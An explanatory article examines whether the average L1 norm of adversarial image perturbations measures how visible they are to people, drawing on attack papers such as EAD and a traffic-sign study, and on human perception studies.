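# The average L1 norm as a measure of how visible adversarial perturbations are

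## Adversarial perturbations and the norms that measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that causes a classifier, a program that labels images, to label it wrongly. In the cases that made the subject well known, the change is too slight for a person comparing the two images to see. Researchers who build such perturbations, or classifiers meant to withstand them, usually use a number calculated from the pixels to report how visible the perturbations are. One such number is the average L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values, averaged over a set of altered images. It is easy to calculate, but it is much less clear how well it matches what people see, and the answer depends partly on what "visible" means.

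### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Images in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each has 784 values. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values.

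Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A reported norm is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) warn that switching one greyscale pixel from full on to full off counts as a change of 1.0 in their figures, not 255.

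A neural-network classifier turns the list into a probability for each label it can assign, then outputs the most probable label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how easily one can make a wrong label the most probable. Write x for the original image and r for the perturbation, a list of the same length that holds the change to each value. The altered image is then x + r, and Szegedy and colleagues called such images "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest r that made the network give x + r a particular wrong label while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1, so that the result was still an image. They report that the search succeeded on every sample they tried, and that the results were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled every altered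 photograph an ostrich.

Adversarial perturbations fool a classifier because of the pattern of the changes, not just their size. For one small network trained on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with an average size of 0.058 (the root-mean-square change per pixel, on the 0–1 scale) that made the network misclassify every digit. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors. The main reason to keep the changes small overall is to make them harder for a person to notice.

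### The four norms

A norm condenses a list of numbers into a single number for its overall size. The norms in this field belong to one family, the Lp norms:

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $r_i$ is the change to the i-th value and n is the number of values. With p = 1 the formula reduces to the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, everything except the largest single change drops out, and the result is the L∞ norm. L0 belongs to the family only by convention: it is the number of values that changed at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was.)

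If an attack changes the image values (100, 120, 60, 200, 30), on the 0–255 scale, to (103, 120, 56, 200, 42), the perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0, 12). Three values changed, so L0 is 3. L1 is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. L2 is the square root of 9 + 16 + 144, which is 13, and L∞ is 12.

| Norm | What it counts | Example, 0–255 scale | Example, 0–1 scale | Largest possible value, 32 × 32 colour image, 0–1 scale |
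|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 3 | 3 | 3,072 |
| L1 | total absolute change | 19 | 0.075 | 3,072 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 13 | 0.051 | 55.43 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 12 | 0.047 | 1 |

The change of 12 contributes 12 of the 19 units in the L1 norm but 144 of the 169 under the square root in the L2 norm, so L2 gives much more weight to large changes. Papers differ in what they count for the L0 norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, count changed colour values, so their maximum is 3,072. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changed, so their maximum for the same image is 1,024.

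The choice of norm also affects which changes an attack makes. An L1 limit counts a unit of change the same wherever it is made, so the most effective attack concentrates its changes on the values that affect the classifier most. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The attack raised the value with the largest weight to its maximum, then moved on to the value with the next largest weight. In an image this produces scattered, strongly altered pixels, an effect that *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares to salt-and-pepper noise.

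A limit on L∞ instead encourages changing every value, because once one value has moved by the permitted amount, moving the others by as much doesn't increase the norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an attack that does this, the fast gradient sign method. It shifts every value by the same small amount ε, up or down depending on which direction increases the classifier's error. Over thousands of values, these small shifts can add up to a large change in the output.

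Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, criticized L∞ as a measure of what people see. It gives a change of ε to the top left pixel the same score as a change of ε to every pixel, though the two do not look equally large to a person. They suggested that L1 or L2 might suit human observers better, because both grow with the number of changed pixels. This is about as direct an argument for L1 as the early literature offers, but they made it in passing and called the matter a technical point of little practical importance. L1 is also not among the three distances that Carlini and Wagner describe as widely used, which are L0, L2 and L∞.

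### Why researchers wanted a number

Measuring visibility matters for security because an attack is most dangerous when nobody recognises it as one. Sharif and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller whose disguise fools an airport's face-recognition system. If a guard notices the disguise, the guard can still stop the traveller. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a software library for such attacks, explains that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect.

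To manage that trade-off automatically, an attacker needs a measure that a computer can evaluate repeatedly. In the digit attack by Biggio and colleagues, the search ran for 500 steps. Each step could add 10 grey levels to the perturbation, up to a total L1 norm of 5,000 spread over 784 pixels. Asking a person to judge the image at every step would be impractical, but a computer can calculate the L1 norm, a sum of absolute differences, almost instantly.

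Defenders also needed to define "small" before they could meaningfully claim that a classifier withstands small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation whose Lp norm stays within some limit ε. The usual score is the share of images that the classifier then misclassifies.

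Some researchers used norms to measure something other than visibility. Biggio and colleagues used distance to represent the attacker's effort. In their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, the inputs were keyword counts and the attacker could only add keywords, so the L1 norm was the number of keywords added. For photographs, the L1 norm has no such direct meaning and serves as a proxy for perception, which researchers knew was rough. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that Lp norms approximate perceptual distance reasonably well, acknowledged that no distance metric measures it perfectly, and left the search for a better one to others.

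### The usual definition

Most papers define an adversarial example by conditions like those that Sharif and colleagues write out. Let F be the classifier, c the correct label of the original x, and x̂ the altered image:

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

An adversarial example meets three conditions: the classifier labels the original image correctly, it labels the altered image wrongly, and the distance D between the two is at most ε. D is normally an Lp norm of the difference. Only the last condition addresses whether the images look alike, and it doesn't involve human judgment. Papers still routinely substitute a norm for human perception in this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, first describes pairs of pictures that seem identical to the human eye and then restates this "mathematically"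 as a very small norm of the difference.

Some definitions of adversarial examples don't use a distance. Alongside the usual formula, Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives a definition that counts an altered image as adversarial if its true label has not changed and the classifier gets it wrong. This includes rotations, blur and plainly visible damage. Borji also cites Elsayed and colleagues, who made altered images that mislead people under time pressure. They observed that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible by definition, nobody could make one for humans.

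The usual definition leaves the choice of ε open, and researchers choose it for different reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a sensible classifier should not react to smaller differences. In their best-known example, on photographs, they set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network converts the values. On MNIST they set it to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. Changes of that size are easy to see, but they defend the value on the grounds that people can still read the digits.

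### Three meanings of "visible"

A change of 0.007 is accepted because nobody can see it, while a change of 0.25 is accepted because the digit is still legible. The word "visible" therefore covers at least three questions about what a person would make of the altered image, and Gilmer and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks helps to separate them.

A perturbation's *perceptibility* is whether a person can tell the altered image from the original. Carlini and Wagner fooled the Inception v3 network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could notice. For larger changes, perceptibility depends on the viewer as well as the picture. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it matters how long people have to look and whether they have any motive to search for differences.

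A perturbation can also be judged by its *conspicuousness*, meaning whether a person who has never seen the original would notice anything odd. Suppose a building uses cameras to detect people on a banned list, while guards who do not know those faces watch for suspicious behaviour. A banned visitor can change their appearance as much as they like, provided the result still looks like an ordinary uncovered face. The guards would recognise the disguise at once if they had an earlier photograph to compare, but they do not.

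A perturbation can also be judged by whether a person would still interpret the content correctly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past a copyright filter. Cropping the picture or filming it off a television screen obviously alters it, but the audience does not mind as long as it can follow the fight.

An alteration can be perceptible without looking suspicious or changing what an image means. Anyone with a "before" picture of a stop sign can see that a sticker has been added, but a passing driver may take it for ordinary vandalism and will still read "stop". An Lp norm compares the altered image with the original, so of these three properties it bears directly only on perceptibility. Even there, Sharif and colleagues found in tests with volunteers that a small norm does not guarantee that images look alike.

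Perceptibility may also be what real attackers care about least. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help, for instance by giving the attacker deniability or more time before being detected, but an attacker who cannot manage it has other options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Borji adds that many systems process images with no person checking them, so an attacker there has no one to hide the changes from. These objections weaken the security case for measuring perceptibility, but they don't affect the scientific question that Szegedy and colleagues raised of why a network should change its answer when the picture has barely changed.

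### Limits on size and limits on location

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker may alter any pixel but must limit the size of the change, either by keeping a chosen norm below ε or by including in the objective a penalty that grows with the norm. In *DARTS*, a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) start from the penalty version and note that the distance between the original and altered images is usually an Lp norm.

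A region-constrained attack may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a given area. The area is defined by a mask, an array with a one for every pixel the attacker may change and a zero for every other. In *LaVAN* (2018), the area is a small box that contains at most 2% of the pixels and sits away from the main object, and the noise inside it is visible. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) replaces part of the image with a printed pattern. Attackers can also limit both the location and the norm of a perturbation. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) multiplies the perturbation by a mask, so that everything outside the area stays at zero, and then runs standard norm-based attacks on what remains.

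## How the average L1 norm is computed and used

Researchers who run norm-bounded attacks usually report the size of their perturbations alongside the success rate. If they give that size as an "average" L1 norm, they may have averaged over the pixels of a single image or over a set of images. The two results can differ by a factor of thousands.

### Averaging over pixels and averaging over examples

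Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used the L1 norm per pixel. For one perturbation r in an image with n pixels, this is

$$\frac{\|r\|_1}{n}$$

The average L1 norm is the average absolute change in a pixel's value, and it stays on the scale of a single pixel regardless of the image's size.

Sitawarin and colleagues, in their study of traffic signs, used the average L1 norm, which for an experiment with m perturbations is

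$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|r^{(k)}\|_1$$

This formula doesn't divide by the number of pixels, so the result grows with the size of the image. For example, replacing each pixel of an altered picture with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the L1 norm of the perturbation, even though the picture looks the same when printed at the same size.

Converting an average L1 norm into an average change per value requires the image size and the pixel scale. The main traffic-sign attack has an average L1 norm of 37.71, and each image has 3,072 values on a 0–1 scale. Dividing the norm by the number of values gives an average change of about 0.012, or roughly 3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

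The conversion can reverse a ranking. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table compares their averages with the traffic-sign figure. The last two columns are calculated by division, and the ImageNet row uses the standard 299 by 299 input of Inception v3, the network they attacked.

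| Images | Average L1 norm | Values per image | Change per value, 0–1 scale | Change per value, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Chen and colleagues) | 22.46 | 784 | 0.0286 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (Chen and colleagues) | 13.62 | 3,072 | 0.0044 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet (Chen and colleagues) | 232.2 | 268,203 | 0.0009 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs (Sitawarin and colleagues) | 37.71 | 3,072 | 0.0123 | 3.1 |

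The ImageNet perturbations are ten times as large as those on MNIST in total change, but about thirty times smaller per value. Chen and colleagues use the distortion per pixel to judge ImageNet the easiest of their three datasets to attack and MNIST the hardest.

Image size also complicates the traffic-sign figure of 37.71. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated each perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarged it and added it to a high-resolution picture of the sign. For the road tests, they printed the signs at 30 by 30 inches. A person at the roadside would see the enlarged version, but the figure evidently describes the small one, since the attack's settings, described below, steer the norm to a little above 30 at that size.

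### A threshold set by eye

The average change per pixel is hard to interpret as a measure of visibility without knowing how large a change people can see. To estimate this, Luo and colleagues attacked three image-recognition networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) with ImageNet photographs resized to 224 or 227 pixels square. They used two attacks. "BFGS", which they adapted from the search by Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the perturbation with the smallest L1 norm that still causes an error. "Sign" is the fast gradient sign method.

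Luo and colleagues then scaled the perturbations up and down and looked at a few hundred of the resulting images to see when the changes became visible. For both attacks, they put the threshold at an L1 norm of about 15 per pixel. In the L∞ norm, the thresholds were about 15 for Sign and 100 for BFGS. They attribute this gap to BFGS concentrating its changes on the main object, which makes its largest change much larger than its average one. Sign spreads its changes evenly, so its average and largest changes are nearly the same.

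Luo and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, but a threshold of 100 only makes sense on the scale from 0 to 255, where 15 is about 6% of the brightness range. They also do not say whether "per pixel" means the sum of a pixel's three colour changes or their average. They probably used the average, because they report Sign thresholds of about 15 for both norms. If every colour value changes by 15, the largest change is 15, but the three changes in each pixel add up to 45. They also write an image of N pixels as a list of N numbers, which is consistent with averaging over colour values.

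If that reading is right, the traffic-sign perturbations, at 3.1 steps per value, are about a fifth of the threshold of 15. If Luo and colleagues instead summed the colours, the comparable figure is 9.4, nearly two-thirds of the threshold. Both comparisons are shaky because they apply a threshold for photographs to tiny pictures of signs that the attackers later enlarged.

Luo and colleagues call perceptibility subjective and describe their values as a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network. For BFGS, they report that perturbations above 15 had become slightly visible in almost all cases. That puts 15 near the top of the range in which perturbations become visible, and some smaller ones were presumably visible already. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and someone who didn't might have missed changes that they caught.

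When they limited perturbations to sizes they judged at most slightly perceptible, the networks still classified between 10% and 20% of the images correctly, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five most probable. They concluded that, at least with these attacks, an imperceptible adversarial perturbation does not exist for every image. A stricter limit would strengthen that conclusion, because weaker perturbations would leave more images correctly classified. But the exact percentages depend on the limit, which a handful of researchers chose.

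### How the traffic-sign attack uses the norm

In the traffic-sign study the L1 norm has two jobs. Sitawarin and colleagues report it as their measure of perceptibility, and their attack also contains it as a penalty. They wanted perturbations that would survive printing and filming from a moving car, so that a classifier would read the sign as a particular wrong sign, the target. With the perturbation written as r, the attack looks for the r that minimises

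$$c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot r)\big)\;+\;\max\big(\|r\|_1,\,L\big)$$

The parts work as follows:

- M is a mask that covers the sign, so the attack wastes none of its permitted change on the background.
- Each τ is a random transformation that imitates a change in viewing angle, brightness or distance. The attack averages over B transformed copies, 128 in the chosen settings, to find a perturbation that works in most of them.
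- F measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target. It is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the target, so it turns negative once the target leads. It stops falling at −K, and a lead larger than K brings no further benefit. Sitawarin and colleagues set K to 100.
- c sets how much success counts against size. With their value of 3, one extra unit of L1 norm pays off only if it lowers the average F by more than a third.
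- The last term is the size penalty, with L set to 30.

The size penalty equals the L1 norm when the norm is above 30, and equals 30 otherwise. Shrinking a perturbation from 40 to 35 therefore improves the objective by 5, while shrinking it from 30 to 20 doesn't improve it. Sitawarin and colleagues chose this form over a plain L1 penalty, which would reward every reduction down to zero, because very small perturbations can vanish when someone prints the sign and films it.

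This setting is reflected in the averages that Sitawarin and colleagues report, which are all above 30 for attacks with the L1 penalty. The lowest is 30.45. For the main classifier, the average L1 norm is 37.71 for altered traffic signs and 34.89 for altered company logos. (They give no norm for a third attack, Custom Sign, which limits only the location of the changes.) Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, the averages are 38.92 for signs and 36.12 for logos. In a separate test on 1,000 small pictures from a standard traffic-sign collection, the average is 31.43.

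So 37.71 does not show how small a perturbation can be and still fool the classifier. It partly shows that somebody set L to 30. A direct check would be to repeat the attack with L at 10 or 20 and see whether the averages follow, but the table of parameter tests has no such run. It does show that other settings move the average a good deal:

| Change from the chosen settings | Success rate, digital images | Success rate, simulated road conditions | Average L1 norm |
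|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.34% | 36.65% | 37.71 |
| K lowered to 50 | 48.21% | 28.58% | 32.89 |
| K raised to 200 | 59.69% | 50.91% | 50.53 |
| No variation in angle or brightness during the attack | 31.89% | 6.26% | 31.87 |
| Stronger variation in viewing angle | 51.79% | 44.88% | 43.70 |

Success under simulated road conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. When K goes from 50 to 200, the average norm rises by about half and the simulated success rate by more than three-quarters. Sitawarin and colleagues describe perturbations with larger norms as more noticeable, but they didn't test this with viewers, so "more noticeable" here means only that the L1 norm went up.

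The average L1 norm is more reliable as a control when comparing attacks. In the test on 1,000 small pictures, Sitawarin and colleagues compared their method with an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's that does not account for changing conditions. They adjusted the older attack to produce perturbations of similar size, with an average L1 norm of 30.45 compared with 31.43 for their own. Both attacks fooled the classifier on more than 97% of the digital images when no road conditions were simulated. Under simulated road conditions, the older attack succeeded 46.74% of the time and theirs succeeded 95.50% of the time. A 3% difference in average size cannot plausibly explain that gap, so the improvement comes from their method's random transformations. This conclusion relies on the L1 norm only as a measure of how much the pixels changed, so it holds even if the two sets of images don't look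 equally altered to a person.

### Attacks that minimise other norms

Comparisons are harder to interpret when the attacks minimise different norms. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran their attack with L2 or L∞ in the penalty and again reported the average L1 norm:

| Norm in the penalty | L | Largest L1 norm possible before the penalty rises | Success rate, digital images | Success rate, simulated road conditions | Average L1 norm |
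|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30 | 30 | 54.34% | 36.65% | 37.71 |
| L2, c = 0.2 | 2 | 111 | 27.04% | 15.09% | 76.74 |
| L2, c = 0.02 | 2 | 111 | 14.03% | 7.76% | 54.13 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 307 | 43.37% | 24.41% | 162.76 |

The L1 version has the smallest average by a wide margin, as expected, since it is the only version that penalized the L1 norm. The third column shows that the comparison was uneven. With L∞ in the penalty and L at 0.1, the attack could change all 3,072 values by 0.1 without being penalized, for a total L1 norm of 307. With L2 and L at 2, spreading the change evenly allows a total of about 111, which is 2 times the square root of 3,072. In the L1 version, the penalty began at 30. Even if L2 or L∞ tracked human vision perfectly, runs with these settings would probably still look worse in the last column.

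The success rates are better evidence for L1 because they don't depend on how size is measured. The L1 version had higher success rates than all three alternatives, both on digital images and under simulated conditions. But this comparison is also limited, because each row used only one pair of settings (or two, for L2), and Sitawarin and colleagues had chosen their starting settings by hand for a high success rate and a low average L1 norm.

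Chen and colleagues give a fuller picture because they scored each attack in several norms. On ImageNet, each of these attacks succeeded every time:

| Attack | Norm it minimises or limits | Average L1 | Average L2 | Average L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, version selected for low L1 | mainly L1 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| Iterative fast gradient method | L∞ | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |

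Each attack scores lowest in the norm it optimises. Measured by L1 norm, EAD's perturbations are about a twentieth the size of those from the iterative fast gradient method, which takes many small steps instead of one large one. Measured by L∞ norm, EAD's are about thirty times larger. Luo and colleagues had the same problem two years earlier, when BFGS caused more errors than Sign at equal L1 norm but fewer at equal L∞ norm. After that, they scored each attack only in the norm it optimised. This is fair to both attacks but doesn't allow a comparison between them, and choosing between the two norms would require evidence about what people see.

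### The case for L1

Chen and colleagues favour L1 partly because it counts all the change in an image, and partly because it encourages sparsity, meaning that few values change. The L0 norm measures sparsity directly, but it is hard to minimise because it jumps by one when a value changes at all, which leaves no gradient to follow. The L1 norm is a common substitute in statistics and image restoration. It changes smoothly except at zero, and minimising it still tends to produce sparse solutions.

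Their attack, EAD (short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks), looks for the perturbation r that minimises

$$c\cdot f(x+r)+\beta\|r\|_1+\|r\|_2^2$$

Here f measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label, and x + r must remain a valid image. The attack is named after elastic-net regularisation, a statistical technique that combines an L1 and an L2 penalty. Setting β to 0 removes the L1 term and gives Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

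The squared L2 penalty on a single change of size a is a², and its slope, 2a, approaches zero as a does, so the attack gains almost nothing by removing a change that is already small. The L1 penalty has the same slope, β, at every size, so it pushes small changes all the way to zero. After each ordinary step of its search, EAD compares every value with the original image. It restores the original value if the difference is at most β, and otherwise moves the value β closer to the original. In most of the EAD experiments β was 0.001, so a change of 0.0006 would be removed and a change of 0.05 would shrink to 0.049. The search repeats this up to 1,000 times for each setting of c, and the changes that remain are those that do the most to mislead the classifier.

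EAD cut the average L1 norm by about 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet compared with the L1 form of the iterative fast gradient method, an earlier attack that also limited L1. However, lowering the L1 norm increased the other norms. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 norm fell from 22.63 to 13.56, but the average largest change to a pixel rose from 0.512 to 0.852 of the full brightness range.

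Chen and colleagues also found that EAD's images were better at fooling a second network that the attack had not used. This network was protected by defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced. EAD's best success rate against it was nearly 99%, compared with nearly 88% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These results support using L1 to build attacks, but they don't show whether L1 reflects what people can see. On that question, Chen and colleagues offer sample images and describe the altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

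Sitawarin and colleagues cite EAD as one of three earlier works that used L1 to measure visibility. Only EAD clearly supports the choice of L1, and it uses the norm mainly to produce sparse perturbations. The second citation is to Carlini and Wagner, who built no attack for L1. The third, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), is a theoretical paper that derives upper limits on how robust a classifier can be and illustrates them with linear and quadratic classifiers. It is about how classifiers behave, so it is an odd source for a claim about what people see.

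In an appendix, Sitawarin and colleagues give the more practical reason that L1 offered the best trade-off between their attacks' success rates and the share of attacks that stopped working under simulated conditions. That is a good reason to put L1 in the attack's objective, but not to report it as perceptibility, because a researcher could minimise one quantity and measure visibility with another. In their work on defences, Sitawarin and colleagues similarly tried training with examples limited by L1, L2 and L∞, and got the best results with L∞.

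In their discussion of limitations, they say it is an open question whether L1 is the best distance for limiting adversarial perturbations. They encourage user studies to find the measure that best approximates human perception, especially for attacks in the physical world.

### What an average over examples hides

Even if the L1 norm of a single perturbation perfectly measured its visibility, averaging over many perturbations would lose information. Part of the loss comes from choosing which perturbations to include.

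Sitawarin and colleagues average the norm over all the images that an attack produced, including those that failed to fool the classifier. Their average confidence, by contrast, covers only successful attacks. For the main traffic-sign attack, nearly half of the images are failures. Against the classifier trained to resist attacks, the success rate on traffic signs fell to 2.53%, so the average norm of 38.92 comes almost entirely from failed attempts. It is a poor guide to the size of the few perturbations that worked, which might have been unusually large.

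The same choice explains why the results list an average of 31.43 for two networks, even though the attack succeeded on 99.07% of the images against the first and 47.77% against the second. The attack was designed for the first network, and the second received the same images, so the perturbations and their average were identical.

Chen and colleagues average the L1 norm only over successful examples, so the averages for two attacks are comparable only when their success rates are similar. On ImageNet, the one-step fast gradient method in its L1 form had an average L1 norm of 61 and succeeded in 1% of cases, while Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average of 232.2 and succeeded in 100%. The lower average doesn't show that the fast gradient method is subtler. With 100 test images, a 1% success rate means that the figure of 61 rests on about one image, probably one that was easy to attack,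 whereas the average for Carlini and Wagner's attack also includes all the difficult ones. An average over successes should therefore be reported with the attack's success rate.

The average L1 norm also depends on the target label, because some wrong labels are much easier to produce than others. For example, it takes a smaller change to make a classifier mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on a single MNIST network, Chen and colleagues report an average L1 norm of 13.93 when they count only the easiest target for each image, 22.46 for a random target and about 32 for the hardest. Sitawarin and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen targets for each picture, so their averages are most comparable to the random-target figure.

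An average also hides the spread. Nine perturbations with an L1 norm of 20 and one with a norm of 200 average 38, almost the same as the figure for the traffic signs. A viewer might miss the nine smaller ones and spot the tenth immediately. The average is therefore the wrong summary for questions such as what share of these images a person would notice, because the answer depends on how many perturbations exceed a threshold.

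Because norms can't be negative, the share of perturbations with a norm above any given value can be no more than the average divided by that value (Markov's inequality). If the threshold of 15 steps per value from Luo and colleagues applied to the traffic signs, it would correspond to a total L1 norm of about 181. The reported average of 37.71 is about 21% of that, so up to about 21% of the perturbations could be above the threshold. If no perturbation had a norm below 30, which the penalty makes likely but doesn't guarantee, the limit would drop to about 5%.

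A histogram of the individual norms, or the share of them above a few chosen values, would replace these limits with actual counts. INSPIRE, the Princeton research group behind the study, has publicly released its code and some of the adversarial traffic signs it made, sorted by type of attack.

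## Why equal L1 norms can look different

Researchers who take a low L1 norm as a sign that a perturbation is hard to see assume that people notice the change only when its norm is above some threshold. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, stated this assumption for Lp norms in general so that they could test it. Under their hypothesis, a single value of p suits human vision, and each image has its own threshold r, the Lp norm at which an average observer starts to see a difference between the original and the altered image. Psychologists call the change at that point a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, such as half the time.

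The L1 norm can measure visibility only if p is 1. For an average over many images to measure it, the threshold must also be roughly the same from image to image, which the hypothesis doesn't require.

Few researchers check whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the match is good, half used the norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

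### What a single threshold assumes

The L1 norm depends only on the sizes of the changes. If one threshold on it separates visible changes from invisible ones, the two changes in each of these pairs must be equally easy to see:

- a change to an animal's eye, and the same change to a corner of the picture
- a solid block of 21 altered pixels, and 21 altered pixels scattered over the image
- a change that brightens every pixel slightly, and one that brightens half of them and darkens the rest in a fine grain
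- a change to red values, and a change of the same size to blue values
- a change to a plain wall, and the same change to a gravel path

Both changes in each pair have the same Lp norm, whatever the value of p. The norms differ only in how they weigh the number of changed pixels against the size of each change. With L1, changing twice as many pixels by half as much gives the same norm.

A 32 by 32 colour image shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose an attacker has a total L1 norm of about 37.8 to spend, close to the average for the main traffic-sign attack. The attacker could change all 3,072 values by 0.0123, or change 21 pixels by 0.6 in each colour channel:

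| | All values change by 0.0123 | 21 pixels change by 0.6 per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 3,072 | 63 |
| L1 norm | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| L2 norm | 0.68 | 4.76 |
| L∞ norm | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Change per altered value, 0–255 scale | 3 | 153 |

The concentrated change leaves 98% of the pixels untouched and moves the rest by more than half the brightness range.

Real attacks can produce both patterns. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took attacks that limit only the L1 norm and capped how far any single value could move. They reran one of the uncapped attacks on the same ImageNet photographs, matching its L1 norm to the capped result. The largest change to any single value had a median of 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it.

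Shirian and colleagues measure how widely a perturbation spreads by dividing the square of its L1 norm by the square of its L2 norm. When all the changes are the same size, this "effective support" equals the number of changed values, so it is 3,072 for the even change in the table and 63 for the concentrated one. In the ImageNet comparison, the median effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

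A cap of 32 steps or less also preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary classifier. Results were more mixed for classifiers trained to resist attacks. Shirian and colleagues used no human observers, so their results don't show which pattern people notice first.

### Whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient

Sharif and colleagues divide the assumption into two claims. The first is that a small norm is *necessary* for similarity, meaning that every altered image that looks like its original has a perturbation with a small norm. The second is that a small norm is *sufficient*, meaning that every perturbation with a small norm leaves the image looking like its original. They argue that both claims are false, although they tested L0, L2 and L∞, not L1.

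Their evidence that images can look alike even when the norm of the change is large comes from two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted until a classifier mislabelled them. The animals look much the same as before, but almost every pixel has a new value because the picture has moved. The L2 norm of the change is at least 15.83.

Sharif and colleagues don't report the L1 norm for these images, but it must be at least about 251. Values on the 0–1 scale can change by at most 1, so the size of each change is at least as large as its square. The squares add up to at least 15.83², or about 251. That is more than six times the average L1 norm for the traffic signs, and the images have the same number of values.

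A person who switched back and forth between the original and rotated images would probably see the picture move, but the rotation preserves the photograph's content and natural look. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using norms to measure conspicuousness or meaning than against using them to measure perceptibility.

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Some saw unaltered images and some saw ordinary adversarial examples. Others saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the classifier, while keeping the norm about the same. For the digits, a team member made these alterations by hand in a photo editor. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

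| Norm and images | Size of the change | Unaltered images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Images altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST digits | between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the digit study, the hand-made alterations changed an average of 4.48% of the 784 pixels, or about 35 pixels, and no pixel could change by more than 1. Their average L1 norm was therefore at most 35, not far above the roughly 32 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs for the hardest target labels. So an L1 norm close to that of ordinary attacks is enough to make people read a different digit.

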